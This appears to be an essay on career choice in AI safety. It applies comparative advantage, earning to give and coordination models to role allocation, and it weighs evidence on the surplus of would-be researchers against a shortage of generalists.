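The two answers differ because Ricardo's countries can divide their labour as finely as they like. Suppose Carlie and Dave could do the same and their group needed exactly one unit of research. Carlie could produce it in half her time and spend the other half on outreach, while Dave did outreach full time. The total would be 1 + 3.5 + 4 = 8.5, which is more than 8. Carlie is the better choice for the research here because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave would give up 4. But if each person has to fill one whole post, the group can't split Carlie's time, and the best assignment depends on how many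 units each person loses by moving.

Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities*, gives the general rule for two people and two posts, based on a 1957 paper by Koopmans and Beckmann. The first person should take post A, and the second post B, if

first person's output in A − first person's output in B > second person's output in A − second person's output in B.

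In one of Heckman's examples, the first worker would produce 1 in post A and 9 in post B, and the second would produce 2 and 11. The first worker has the higher ratio in favour of B (9 against 5.5), but if each post holds only one person, the second should take B, for a total of 12 instead of 11. If B had room for both, they would produce 20. Heckman concludes that neither absolute nor comparative advantage settles these problems. The answer depends on opportunity cost, which is what the group gives up by using a person in one place instead of another.

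All of this assumes that the two outputs add up. Sometimes they multiply, as when a finding is useless until somebody explains it to the people who could act on it. If the value produced is research × outreach, the totals become

Carlie in research and Dave in outreach: 2 × 4 = 8

Carlie in outreach and Dave in research: 7 × 1 = 7

Now Carlie should do the research. The better assignment again depends on the ratios, because 2 × 4 is greater than 7 × 1 exactly when 4/1 is greater than 7/2.

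80,000 Hours says in an appendix that its example still works when outputs multiply, with Dave in research. But the appendix changes Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3 without comment. With a 3, the totals are 7 and 6, and Dave's ratio is lower than Carlie's, so comparing ratios and comparing differences lead to the same assignment of roles. 80,000 Hours is right that interdependent roles can create a need for coordination, but its advice about who should do what doesn't hold for the people in the original table.

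Adding the values of the two jobs is probably the better model when they are in separate organisations, such as a research post at a university and a teaching post at a charity. Multiplying them is more accurate for two founders of a small project, because bad work by either can ruin it. When dividing the work, the founders should therefore ask how much one job would be worth if the other went badly.

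Sometimes one person is better at everything by the same proportion, and Ricardo's rule gives no answer. Suppose two people have general abilities of 3 and 2, and two posts multiply ability by 10 and by 4. Putting the more able person in the bigger post produces 30 + 8 = 38, while swapping them produces 12 + 20 = 32. Economists call this a scale-of-operations model, and Dupuy, in *The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change*, treats it as a different principle from comparative advantage. This model may fit the choice of an organisation's leader better than Ricardo's rule does.

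### Paying other people to do the work

In another 80,000 Hours example, 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave can either work directly on a problem or "earn to give" (take a well-paid job and donate the money). Each direct worker costs $2.

| Type of person | Value produced in direct work | Money donated if earning |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all 30 Daves earn to give, they donate $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work, but this group produces only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn to give, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

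The useful comparison is output per dollar, because dollars and units of good can't be subtracted from each other. Putting a Carlie into direct work costs $6 ($2 in salary and $4 in lost donations) and produces 3 units of good, or 0.5 per dollar. Putting a Dave there costs $4 and produces 0.25 per dollar.

Christiano (2013) reaches a similar rule in rough notes on earning to give. Someone should leave a project and fund it instead only if the person they would hire has a higher ratio of output on the project to salary elsewhere than they do. For example, if Carlie left the project for a job paying $4, she could hire two people away from $2 jobs. They would produce 2 units in total, while she would have produced 3 by staying.

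An engineer who could earn five times a researcher's salary may not be able to fund five researchers of equal ability, because people that able could usually earn as much as the engineer and so may be far more expensive to hire. People often overlook this, and Christiano's rule corrects the mistake. Good researchers are often an exception, because they love research and will accept low pay to do it. Christiano also notes that someone who cares about a project will often work harder and more creatively on it than someone who is there for the salary.

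The same reasoning applies to support roles that involve no donations. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced AI safety staff sometimes have to manage people even when management isn't their comparative advantage. A mediocre researcher who is a decent manager could free one of them to do research.

### When it is worth coordinating

Carlie and Dave did not need to coordinate when both could do outreach. Coordination matters when each extra person in a role adds less than the one before (diminishing returns), or when roles make each other more valuable (complementarity). A research group may want one economist and one biologist but have little use for a second economist. Organising events and marketing them are complementary, since an event achieves little if nobody hears about it.

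Splitting the roles can be best even if returns don't drop to zero after the first person. If value equals √research + √outreach, Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 3.65, compared with 3.41 the other way round and 3.32 if both do outreach. But if value rises with the square of the work in each role, it is again best for both to do outreach, which produces 121, compared with 50 for the better split.

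A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), a forum post by Denise Melchin, objected that these effects fade when there are many jobs, because the hundredth operations worker adds almost as much as the ninety-ninth. On this view, each person can just ask where they would add the most now. 80,000 Hours partly agrees and suspects that comparative advantage matters more in small groups than in large populations.

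The objection is strong for broad categories such as technical research, but weaker for grantmaking, where perhaps 30 to 60 people do the work, or for a single post such as head of operations. It also assumes that only one person is deciding. If 200 people hear of the same 20 vacancies and all train for them, most will not get one, even though each was right about the need when they started.

Coordination is also more useful if a group's skills don't match its needs. Suppose a group of 100 people needs 50 researchers and 50 operations staff. If half suit each role, everyone can take the one they do better. If 70 suit research and 30 suit operations, 20 of the 70 should move to operations, ideally the ones who would lose the least by switching. 80,000 Hours thought in 2018 that the effective altruism community was badly mismatched in this way, with a far higher share of philosophers than the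 general population.

Coordination can help even when people have the same abilities. If Carlie and Dave would each produce 2 in research and 7 in outreach, together they would produce 7 if they competed for the same outreach post, but 9 if one took the outreach post and the other took the research post, regardless of who took which.

### When the other person won't move

Coordination also requires other people to respond to what someone does. In 80,000 Hours' example, suppose Dave has already taken the outreach post and will stay there whatever Carlie does. Carlie would then add nothing by choosing outreach and 2 units by choosing research, so she should do research, and the group would produce 6 units instead of 8.

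This example assumes that Dave has already secured the post. If he has only applied for it, Carlie should apply too. Even if Dave then did nothing, the employer would gain 3 units by hiring her instead of him, which is more than the 2 she would add in research. If he took the research post instead, the group would get the full 8.

Often Carlie won't know what Dave will do. Suppose he holds the outreach post, she has to commit first, and there is a probability *p* that he will move to research once she has committed to outreach. If she chooses research, the total is 6 for certain. If she chooses outreach, the expected total is

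8 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 + 4 × *p*,

which is more than 6 only if *p* is above one half. She should therefore choose outreach if she thinks Dave is more likely than not to move. A phone call to Dave would be worth a lot here.

According to 80,000 Hours, how much people respond to the community's needs depends on whether they hear about those needs, are willing to act on them and agree about what is best. It thinks effective altruists respond to some degree, though slowly. In AI safety, for example, someone who worries most about dangerous weapons may not care that a project on deceptive models has lost its only engineer.

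### Relative fit

80,000 Hours adds a factor called relative fit, which is how good someone would be at a role compared with other members of their community. Personal fit compares them with everyone likely to take the job. A competent event manager might be average among the people who usually apply for such jobs, giving them a personal fit of 1, but twice as good as anyone else in the AI safety community who would consider one, giving them a relative fit of 2.

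80,000 Hours combines the factors in a formula that it describes as very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital potential + role impact potential) × (personal fit + relative fit).

Personal fit still matters alongside comparative advantage, partly because people who do well in a job gain more career capital and are more likely to stay, and partly because other people may not adjust their choices of role in response to one's own.

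The formula gives the wrong answer for Dave. He is closer to Carlie's level in outreach than in research, so both kinds of fit are higher for outreach. Outreach also has the greater impact, so unless research offers far more career capital, he would choose outreach and the group would lose 2 units. The formula gives the right answer only if Dave first reduces his estimate of the value of outreach to almost nothing because Carlie will fill the post, and that change is enough to decide the choice without considering relative fit.

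Relative fit is more useful as a clue about which jobs other people would struggle to fill. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who concluded that he could do more good outside clinical medicine. Few other researchers in the community had medical training, and public health contacts are valuable for work on pandemics, so he thought his comparative advantage was probably in research on biological risks.

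People can also belong to several communities, such as effective altruism and AI safety. 80,000 Hours suggests they give more weight to communities that share their aims and respond to them. It expects that considering personal fit and the most important community will capture much of what matters.

### How one person can gather evidence

80,000 Hours advises people to start by ranking roles as they would if nobody coordinated, then adjust the ranking if they find good evidence about other candidates. This is sensible because comparative advantage is much harder to judge than personal fit. A person comparing five roles needs to make five estimates of their own performance, while finding the best way to divide ten people among those roles would require 50 estimates.

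Errors also add up when a comparison uses more estimates. Suppose each number in Carlie and Dave's table is an estimate with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Dave scores 3 units higher in outreach than in research, so there is only about a 2% chance that he is really better at research. The arrangement that looks best leads by 2 units, and that lead depends on all four numbers, so there is about a 16% chance that the other arrangement is really better.

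Dividing roles is easiest when two people know each other and are considering the same two roles. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They compared themselves and concluded that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt could earn more. Todd took the job, though earning might have been his best option if he had been choosing alone.

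More often, one person's choice of role affects which roles other people take. Suppose Ana would produce 8 units running a fellowship and 6 in a policy job. If she runs the fellowship, Ben gets the policy job and produces 3 there, for a total of 11. If she takes the policy job, Cleo runs the fellowship and produces 7, for a total of 13. Ana should therefore take the policy job, even though she herself would produce more running the fellowship.

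But whoever misses out on a role will do something else. That person is Cleo if Ana runs the fellowship and Ben if Ana goes into policy. If Cleo's next-best option is more than 2 units better than Ben's, Ana should run the fellowship after all.

Ana is unlikely to know Ben and Cleo, but the hiring managers will. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much she and their other candidates would each achieve in the role, and what the others would do if they weren't hired. Managers may not be able to discuss named applicants, but they can often describe the typical finalist. Employers also do some of this coordination, since many don't want to hire someone who could do far more good elsewhere. Ana can help by telling each employer honestly about her other options.

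80,000 Hours also suggests asking the organisation how large a yearly donation would make it equally happy without the applicant. Christiano objects that an employer knows little about what an applicant could earn and may doubt that the donations would ever arrive, whereas it benefits directly from having her on the staff. To keep the employer to facts it knows, he prefers to ask what the last person hired was like, and whether the applicant suits the job better than that person did, relative to each one's other options.

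Surveys can help people judge their comparative advantage, but only if they cover both the skills that organisations need and the skills that people have. A shortage of engineers doesn't make engineering someone's comparative advantage if hundreds of better engineers are about to apply. When 80,000 Hours wrote its article, it had surveyed needs but not skills. It had the impression that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were common backgrounds in the community and that the arts and humanities were rare. That impression is now eight years old and wasn't specific to AI safety.

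### Missing prices

In an ideal market, nobody would need to know about the other candidates. Suppose there is a charge of 4 units for taking the outreach post, and research is free. Carlie would keep 3 units in outreach and 2 in research, so she chooses outreach. Dave would keep nothing in outreach and 1 unit in research, so he chooses research. They reach the best arrangement even though each considers only their own options. Any charge between 3 and 5 units would work.

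Heckman's notes prove that such prices exist for any number of workers and posts, as long as everyone knows what each match would produce and moving between posts is free. AI safety has no such prices. Salaries in the field don't track how much good a person does, so Dave can't tell from them that the outreach post is better left to Carlie.

Employers who each hire the best applicant can also end up with a bad arrangement. In another of Heckman's examples, one worker would produce 5 in post A and 1 in post B, and a second would produce 6 and 4. If A's manager hires first and picks the second worker, the total is 6 + 1 = 7. If the manager picks the first worker instead, the total is 5 + 4 = 9. To get the higher total, A's manager would have to turn down the best applicant for the sake of another organisation, which few managers will do unless asked.

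### Shortages that don't last

A person's comparative advantage can change just because someone else joins. A commenter on Melchin's post imagined someone who is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is the more urgent need, so this person takes the operations job and the colleague does research. Then a newcomer arrives who is even better at operations, and the first person finds it hard to return to research.

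Suppose there is one research post and one operations post, the colleague produces 1 unit in either, and a unit of operations is worth two of research. Before the newcomer arrives, moving the first person to operations raises the yearly total from 3.75 to 4, a gain of 0.25. If they can't move back once the newcomer arrives, the group loses the 0.75 they would have added in research each year, so one year of that loss cancels three years of the earlier gain.

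Because earlier shortages, such as the one of web developers, had already ended, one commenter concluded that whatever 80,000 Hours recommended would almost certainly no longer be the best option by the time they had trained for it. An 80,000 Hours employee replied that this was much too strong, because the organization already tried to account for such changes in its recommendations.

How much current shortages matter depends on how long the training takes. An experienced manager who could start next month can respond to this year's shortage. A student who needs four years should give more weight to skills that are rare in the wider population, because 80,000 Hours expects the community to become more like that population as it grows. Needs also change with size. One commenter guessed that a community ten times as large might need ten times as many operations staff but only two to five times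 as many people thinking about strategy.

### Disagreement about goals

People with different goals can sometimes help each other by working on each other's preferred cause. Melchin imagines Allison, who cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, and Bettina, who cares most about AI but has experience as a farm-animal campaigner. Suppose each would produce 4 units in the field she trained for and 1 in the field she prefers. If both work in the field they trained for, Allison's favourite cause gets 4 units from Bettina instead of 1 from Allison, and Bettina's gains in the same way, so both are better off by their own standards.

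Such a deal would be hard to arrange and keep. Commenters pointed out that it is difficult to find someone of similar ability to swap with, and that if Bettina changes her mind after three years, Allison may have built a career she can't easily leave. Melchin concedes that explicit swaps are unlikely to work in most cases, and suggests that a donor could instead give money to the cause a person leaves.

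Smaller compromises seem more realistic. One commenter believed AI was the bigger danger but worked on biological risks because of his comparative advantage. The work still motivated him because he thought both risks were important, but he had struggled with motivation in public health, which he considered much less important. Someone in AI safety would probably find it easier to move between two research agendas they respect than to join one they think is useless.

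### Taking a job you do poorly

Dave's move to research may be worse than it looks in the table, because supervising him also takes work. Christiano points out that managing and training people uses up an organisation's time, so someone who does two-thirds as much work as a colleague may be worth much less than two-thirds as much. If supervising either of them uses up a third of what the better worker produces, the weaker one is worth only half as much. If supervising Dave takes more than the 1 unit he produces, the research post should stay empty.

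Dave may also learn less, build a worse reputation and leave sooner than he would in work he does well. The table leaves out these losses, which are a reason not to ask people to give up a lot of fit for small gains to the group. The best arrangement beats the alternative by 2 units, which isn't much if Dave spends years in a job that doesn't advance his career.

Carlie should have the outreach post even if Dave does nothing, because their total would be 7 units, compared with 6 if Carlie did research. So Dave should step aside for Carlie, but he needn't become a researcher. If he can find a third job where he would add more than 1 unit, perhaps doing outreach for another organisation, he should take it.

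## Why so many people aim for research

Carlie and Dave could easily have competed for the same outreach post. In AI safety, it seems more common for too many people to want research posts.

Two organisations made this case in April 2026. Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field, and Constellation is a centre in Berkeley for people who work on AI safety. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, they gave these estimates:

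| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 |
| Qualified applicants for a typical vacancy | dozens | often 0–5 |
| People already doing the work | a few thousand | a few hundred |

Both columns include policy programmes, so they don't separate technical work from everything else. The research column has fellowships in policy research, and the other has two programmes for people going into American and European policy. Zurek, who sorted the programmes differently in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guessed that they train several hundred people a year. The clearest gap is in training for people who would run programmes, recruit staff or manage organisations. Kairos and Constellation think existing field-building programmes lead to only 5 to 10 such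 hires a year.

### How good the numbers are

Kairos and Constellation estimated the number of research fellows partly from private information and partly by extrapolating from data that ends in late 2024. Zurek gives the same range, but this doesn't look like an independent estimate. The figure may also count some people twice, because many newcomers go through several programmes in a row.

About seven or eight people train for research for every one who trains for other work. Kairos and Constellation's own figures suggest that the field is already more lopsided, with about ten researchers for every person in another role. The 2025 count of the field found a much more even split between technical and non-technical work, though its non-technical total probably includes many policy researchers. Without better figures on who works in the field, we can't tell from the ratio of fellows whether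 too many people are training for research.

According to the 2025 count, the field grew by about 40% a year from 2022. Even if it now employs 3,000 people, growth at that rate would add about 1,200 jobs of all kinds a year, roughly half the expected number of research fellows. Hiring may have sped up since that count, some fellows already have jobs, and others will replace people who leave. But many of this year's fellows who want a research job probably won't get one.

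MATS reports a much better result for its own fellows. According to Zurek, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Zurek expects most other fellowships to do no better and perhaps worse, especially short or remote ones.

The figures on applicants are the weakest. Kairos and Constellation spoke to about 30 senior leaders over six months, but the numbers come from their own hiring and from anecdotes. They don't name the employers or say how many hiring rounds the numbers are based on. They also announced a new programme for generalists in the same post, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. But Kairos runs SPAR, so it was partly arguing that one of its own main programmes had become less urgent.

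The number of qualified applicants also depends heavily on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation counted people who were competent, committed to the mission and familiar with the field beyond an introductory course. Suppose 300 people apply, of whom a fifth are competent enough, a quarter are committed and a tenth know the field well. If these qualities are unrelated, only one or two applicants will have all three. If the employer is willing to teach the field, 15 will qualify.

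Zurek also concludes that generalists are hard to find, especially experienced heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Based on anecdotes, Zurek has the impression that employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who care less about the mission. But Zurek relied on five unpublished interviews and on posts by other people in the field, including several from the same few weeks, so this is only partly independent evidence. Zurek also suspects a shortage of leaders, but found no systematic data on it. Kairos and Constellation list founders among the hardest people to find, but Zurek found no solid evidence of a founder shortage and no incubator that had reported one.

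### A path with visible steps

A newcomer aiming for research can take BlueDot's introductory course, followed by the technical course ARENA, then SPAR and then MATS, before applying for junior research jobs. Most people won't get through every stage, but they can always see what to try next. According to Kairos and Constellation, a generalist, by contrast, typically runs a strong university group and then hopes a field-building organisation will hire them.

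The available programmes reflect this difference. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists 22 options for people who already know a little about the field. Nine appear to be for technical research and eight for policy and governance. The other five cover everything else, including journalism, communications and organising university groups.

Perhaps so many research programmes exist because so many people already wanted to do research, so a list of programmes doesn't show that they cause people to choose it. Kairos's Pathfinder programme is some evidence that the interest came first. It trains university group organisers in field-building, yet the vast majority still intend to become researchers. More programmes for generalists might therefore change fewer minds than Kairos and Constellation hope.

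Fellowships also give people credentials. A fellow leaves with a project and a mentor who can recommend them, and MATS's interviews suggest that employers trust such recommendations more than almost anything else. Generalists have had few ways to get similar credentials. Kairos and Constellation say employers won't give an untested junior candidate a critical operations job, and there is almost nowhere else for that person to prove themselves.

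Research can be the sensible first step even for someone who doesn't want to be a researcher. Zurek argues that people who want to start an organisation need credibility to attract funding or a place in an incubator, and that they usually gain that credibility through research programmes. Those programmes select for research skills, so they turn away many people who might have been good founders. Zurek also believes that a large share of AI safety nonprofit leaders are or were researchers, but hasn't counted them.

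### Pay and status

Zurek says that technical jobs typically pay better, and 80,000 Hours found the same for the median job. So some data supports pay as a reason people aim for research, but the pay gap may be due more to AI companies competing for technical staff than to how much nonprofits value research.

Some generalist jobs pay well. Kairos (2026) offered generalists a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where programme managers and heads of programmes could earn up to $270,000. Kairos had just received $50 million from Coefficient Giving, so smaller organisations may not be able to match these salaries. Still, it makes sense to check current advertisements before ruling out generalist work because of the pay.

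The evidence on status is mostly opinion. Zurek thinks AI safety rewards researchers more than people who lead organisations, while most companies and political parties do the reverse. The leader of a small nonprofit takes on more risk and responsibility than a researcher, often without more pay or recognition. If Zurek is right, someone who would do both jobs equally well has little personal reason to lead.

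*The career and the community*, a 2019 essay about jobs at effective altruism organisations, explains how a path can become prestigious without anyone intending it. Much of the reasoning also applies to research fellowships. The people who give advice and money tend to work at these organisations and think the work is important. Newcomers admire them and want to stay in their circle. Each organisation also encourages as many people as possible to apply, because it wants the best candidates. Newcomers see how many people apply and assume that so many can't be wrong. The organisations then reject more people, which makes them look even more prestigious.

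An acceptance rate is a poor measure of a programme's value for the same reason. Zurek reports, from then unpublished research, that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a programme with 60 places gets 2,000 applications one year and 4,000 the next, its acceptance rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, even if none of the extra applicants are suitable. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones also rose.

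### Who arrives, and who advises them

Many people discover AI safety through university groups. Zurek says the organisers of these groups usually study computer science or something similar, so research is an obvious way to use their degree. It may also be the best choice for many of them. A field that recruits programmers will have many members who want to do technical work, which raises the question of whether it should recruit more widely.

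Once people enter a research fellowship, most of the experienced people they meet are researchers. A mentor who has discussed experiments with a fellow for three months can judge whether the fellow should do more of them, but may have no idea whether the fellow could run a conference. Kairos and Constellation say that these fellowships seem much better at turning open-minded people into researchers than at making researchers consider other careers. They describe the evidence as anecdotal, and nobody seems to have asked fellows about their plans before and after a programme.

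Formal career advice is probably a smaller cause now than it once was, since 80,000 Hours ranks field-building among the most important paths. But people also absorb advice from their friends. *The career and the community* describes how its author started a job search convinced that it would be easy to get into AI safety. The author couldn't remember reading this in any article and had picked it up mostly from other students. The essay argues that careful advice loses most of its detail as people pass it on, leaving only a shared sense of which jobs are impressive.

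### How sensible choices crowd one path

A career path can become crowded even if everyone tries to do as much good as possible. People usually judge research by what existing researchers have achieved. That reflects the average value of a researcher, but people choosing a role need to know how much one more researcher would add.

Suppose that *N* equally able researchers together produce 100 × √*N* units of good, and that each person in field-building produces 4. With 400 researchers, the total is 2,000, an average of 5 each. A 401st researcher would add only about 2.5, perhaps because others are already working on the best questions and the best mentors have no time left, so that person would do more good in field-building. But someone who compares the average of 5 with 4 will choose research.

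People who reason this way will keep choosing research until the average output per researcher falls to 4 units, which happens at 625 researchers. The best number is only about 156, because beyond that point another researcher adds less than the 4 units they would add in field-building. In total, 625 people produce 2,500 units if they all do research, and 3,125 if 156 do research and the rest do field-building.

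The numbers are invented, and the result depends on returns to research falling this quickly while returns to field-building don't fall. It also depends on everyone being equally good. A newcomer who is far better than the average researcher could add more than 4 units even in a crowded field. But most people can't be far better than average, and those who wrongly think they are will make the crowding worse.

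News about shortages also arrives late. An employer first has to fail to fill a post, perhaps more than once. Then someone has to notice that other employers have the same problem and write about it. People read this, retrain and apply, often a year or more after the shortage began. The delay is worse in policy, where the most comprehensive public account of hiring needs that Zurek could find was from 2023.

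So a person can respond to a real shortage and arrive after it has ended, as would-be web developers did a few years earlier. According to Kairos, MATS launched a track for founders and field-builders within months of the April post, other new programmes started, and many more people began to move from research into generalist work. If this continues, someone who starts to retrain now may face much stronger competition than the April figures suggest.

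### The case for research

Kairos and Constellation say that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that a shortage of generalists does more than a shortage of researchers to stop the field from turning money and ideas into results. They don't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. A researcher could still do more good, since every AI company could adopt the same safety technique.

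They also make an exception for the best researchers. They think the field gains less from additional researchers than it used to, "especially outside the top 10% of research talent", so their argument gives someone who is confident of being in the top 10% little reason to leave research.

Few people can be that confident in advance. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, someone at the 90th percentile of forecasts has only about a 23% chance of ending up in the top tenth. The chance is about 7% at the median and 38% at the 98th percentile. Someone at the 98th percentile should probably still try research, because their chance is nearly four times the average. But this means most people who reasonably hope to be among the best will turn out not to be.

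Research is less crowded at some levels than others. The employers MATS interviewed wanted more senior people who could supervise others. Zurek says that research managers are especially hard to find, and that they don't have to be great researchers themselves. Information security is also less crowded. Nearly half of the jobs at leading AI companies on 80,000 Hours' board called for security skills, but very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety. A person with a technical background can therefore do technical work other than junior research.

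Most future senior researchers will come from today's junior ones. If half of those junior researchers left for operations, there might be even fewer experienced mentors in five years. That argument is weaker if AI systems soon take over much of the research, and Kairos and Constellation think this may happen earlier for research than for most other work.

The number of fellowships is also a poor measure of what the field needs. People learn research largely by working closely with someone who already does it. Few ordinary employers offer training in AI safety research, but thousands teach people to manage projects, recruit staff and keep a budget. The field could therefore need as many generalists as researchers and still need fewer fellowships for them. These employers don't teach people how AI safety works, as Kairos and Constellation would point out, but people can also learn that without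 a fellowship.

Zurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite huge numbers of applicants. Either good candidates are still scarce, or the programmes are failing to recognise them.

### What happens when generalists apply

Generalists may struggle to find paid work in AI safety, even though people say the field is short of them. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, describes volunteering for two AI safety organisations. Marais interviewed users and redesigned the events page for one, and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database for the other. Two careers advisers and several people at a conference said the field needed these skills, but Marais rarely saw them on job boards. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had some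 promising leads but no paid contract in AI safety.

Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public. Marais doubted that this was a good use of time for most people outside communications, and a commenter who wanted to hire generalists agreed. That commenter thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do, though this can be hard for people applying for some roles, such as recruiting. Another commenter said bluntly that such demands exist because there are too many applicants and too little money to employ them.

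Marais also worried about exploitation. People who are frightened about AI may accept unpaid work because they need experience and because others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. An organisation that can get a free website from a volunteer has less reason to create a paid job, even if it needs the work done.

In a later comment, Marais wondered whether talk of a bottleneck was partly about money that hadn't arrived yet. Many people expect stock market listings by AI companies to make donors much richer, and Kairos and Constellation say funding may grow a lot in the next two or three years. If it does, the field may need far more grantmakers and programme managers in 2028 than it can pay for now. That is a good reason to build relevant skills without giving up a current salary.

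Some people do succeed. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who was a school principal in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in evaluation and consulting, and got a full-time job in AI safety after about a year of trying. People who succeed are more likely to write a guide to how they did it, so neither this story nor Marais's shows what usually happens.

*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* attributes skilled people's failure to find roles to the market rather than to the candidates. Commenters on Zurek's review also thought employers were looking in too few places. Zurek had written that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a commenter questioned this, Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional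 network and their job titles rarely mention field-building. A second commenter disagreed, pointing out that the environmental movement alone has been organising people for more than a century, and that tens of thousands of people do similar work in labour, religious and health movements. Another commenter objected that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few programmes open to people elsewhere are for technical applicants.

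Employers do have some reason for caution. An organiser who commented on Kairos and Constellation's post had struggled to hire from outside the field, because knowledge of the field turned out to matter a lot. This organiser found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. That may be a good test of ability, but it leaves out people who can't afford to volunteer.

People disagree about how long it takes to learn about the field, and the answer matters for hiring. Employers are wrong to insist on previous knowledge if a good manager can pick it up in three weeks, but they may be right if it takes a year. But an organisation that puts the cost of an empty junior post at about $272,000, the average answer in Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, should be willing to pay a capable outsider to learn for three months, unless nobody has time to teach them.

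### What has changed since April

In April, Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, which gives generalists three months in Berkeley with a mentor, a stipend and a project budget. The first cohort had 27 residents and ran from June to August 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes what they worked on.

One resident interviewed more than ten managers in the field, most of whom had probably never been trained to manage, and started a series of workshops for them. Two others organised a three-day event for experienced professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Another built Talent Commons, a shared database where employers can look up people who have agreed to let programmes share their applications. Several residents worked as assistants to senior leaders or helped new organisations recruit.

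These projects show that the residents found useful things to do, but not that employers will hire them. The organisers hope to place most of the residents who want a job within 12 months of the end of the programme, so nobody can judge the result properly until August 2027. Even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because the programme chose people who might have found work anyway. Most of the residents also worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. If they find jobs in those areas, their success will be weak evidence of demand for someone who wants to manage budgets or contracts.

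Gen Stream, a new programme in London, is much shorter. Participants complete a practical work test, try several kinds of generalist task and then work in a small team on a real problem from a partner organisation. They leave with an assessed sample of their work and a recommendation about which kind of role suits them. This provides some of the evidence that generalists have lacked without a long commitment, though it is unclear how much weight employers will give it.

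Kairos grew from three people in January to 12 by its later announcement, when it was hiring for ten more roles. It had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, but it didn't say how many were generalists. No survey since April seems to show whether the shortage has eased.

### What should change one person's mind

A broad claim that the field needs generalists should only slightly influence an undecided person's choice. Thousands of others have read it, and some are already acting on it. The claim also describes an average over many jobs, most of which the person couldn't get or wouldn't want.

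The applicant figures matter mainly because they affect how replaceable a person would be. Suppose a junior research post has a role value of 10 and a programme management post has a role value of 4. The research post attracts dozens of qualified people, so someone with a fit of 1.3 might be only slightly ahead of a runner-up with a fit of 1.2. The management post has only one other qualified applicant, with a fit of 0.8, and the same person would have a fit of 1.3 there too. The gains are

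Research post: 10 × (1.3 − 1.2) = 1

Management post: 4 × (1.3 − 0.8) = 2

The management post is the better choice here even though it is much less important. But the shortage only helps applicants the employer would consider qualified, and hundreds don't yet meet the requirements.

So candidates benefit most from finding out which group they are in. A hiring manager can say how many finalists in the last round were good enough, what ruled out the others, and whether the post is still empty. If the manager says the last search failed and the candidate would have reached the final stage, that is strong evidence for applying. The general shortage doesn't apply to that job if the manager turned away ten good candidates. A short paid contract would be even better evidence, and Marais thinks such contracts could help both sides.

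The same standard applies to research. If a mentor who has supervised 20 beginners would rank someone among the best two, that person has a good reason to pursue research, even though many others are aiming for it too. Someone who has never been compared with other beginners in this way, and who chose research because it was the only path they could see, should try at least one other kind of work before applying to a fifth research fellowship.

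## Building general aptitudes or aiming at one path

Someone who has found a kind of work they like still has to decide how narrowly to prepare for it. They could train for one job, such as testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, or build a skill that many jobs need, such as managing people. The narrow training is worth more if the job still exists when they finish and suits them. Otherwise, the broad skill keeps more of its value.

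### Karnofsky's aptitudes

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped build Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for broad skills in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021). Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Karnofsky thought 80,000 Hours tended to emphasise paths to particular roles in particular causes. He suggested people instead choose an aptitude, build it wherever they can excel, and look later for a way to use it.

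He lists nine aptitudes: running organisations, rising within political institutions, researching the big questions that guide longtermists' priorities, communicating ideas, founding organisations, building communities, software engineering, information security and academia. He admits that the last two are hardly different from career paths.

Karnofsky describes signs that a person is on track for most of these aptitudes. Someone learning to run organisations should be getting raises, promotions and, above all, glowing references from impressive close colleagues. A community builder should, within one to three years, have a group with at least ten regulars, a handful of whom seem likely to devote much of their careers to the cause. A would-be researcher should be writing steadily, making new points that matter and convincing several people whose judgement they respect. He guesses that someone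 who suits research very well would mostly reach this point in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky says he thinks most people are wrong about where they will be working in ten years. He imagines two project managers, one who hopes to move to an effective altruist organisation and one who wants to find out whether they are good at managing projects. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has an important, unforeseen job for a good one. The first person's plan has failed, but the second could still learn whether they were good at the work. A promotion is decent evidence that someone can manage but little evidence that a particular job will exist in 15 years.

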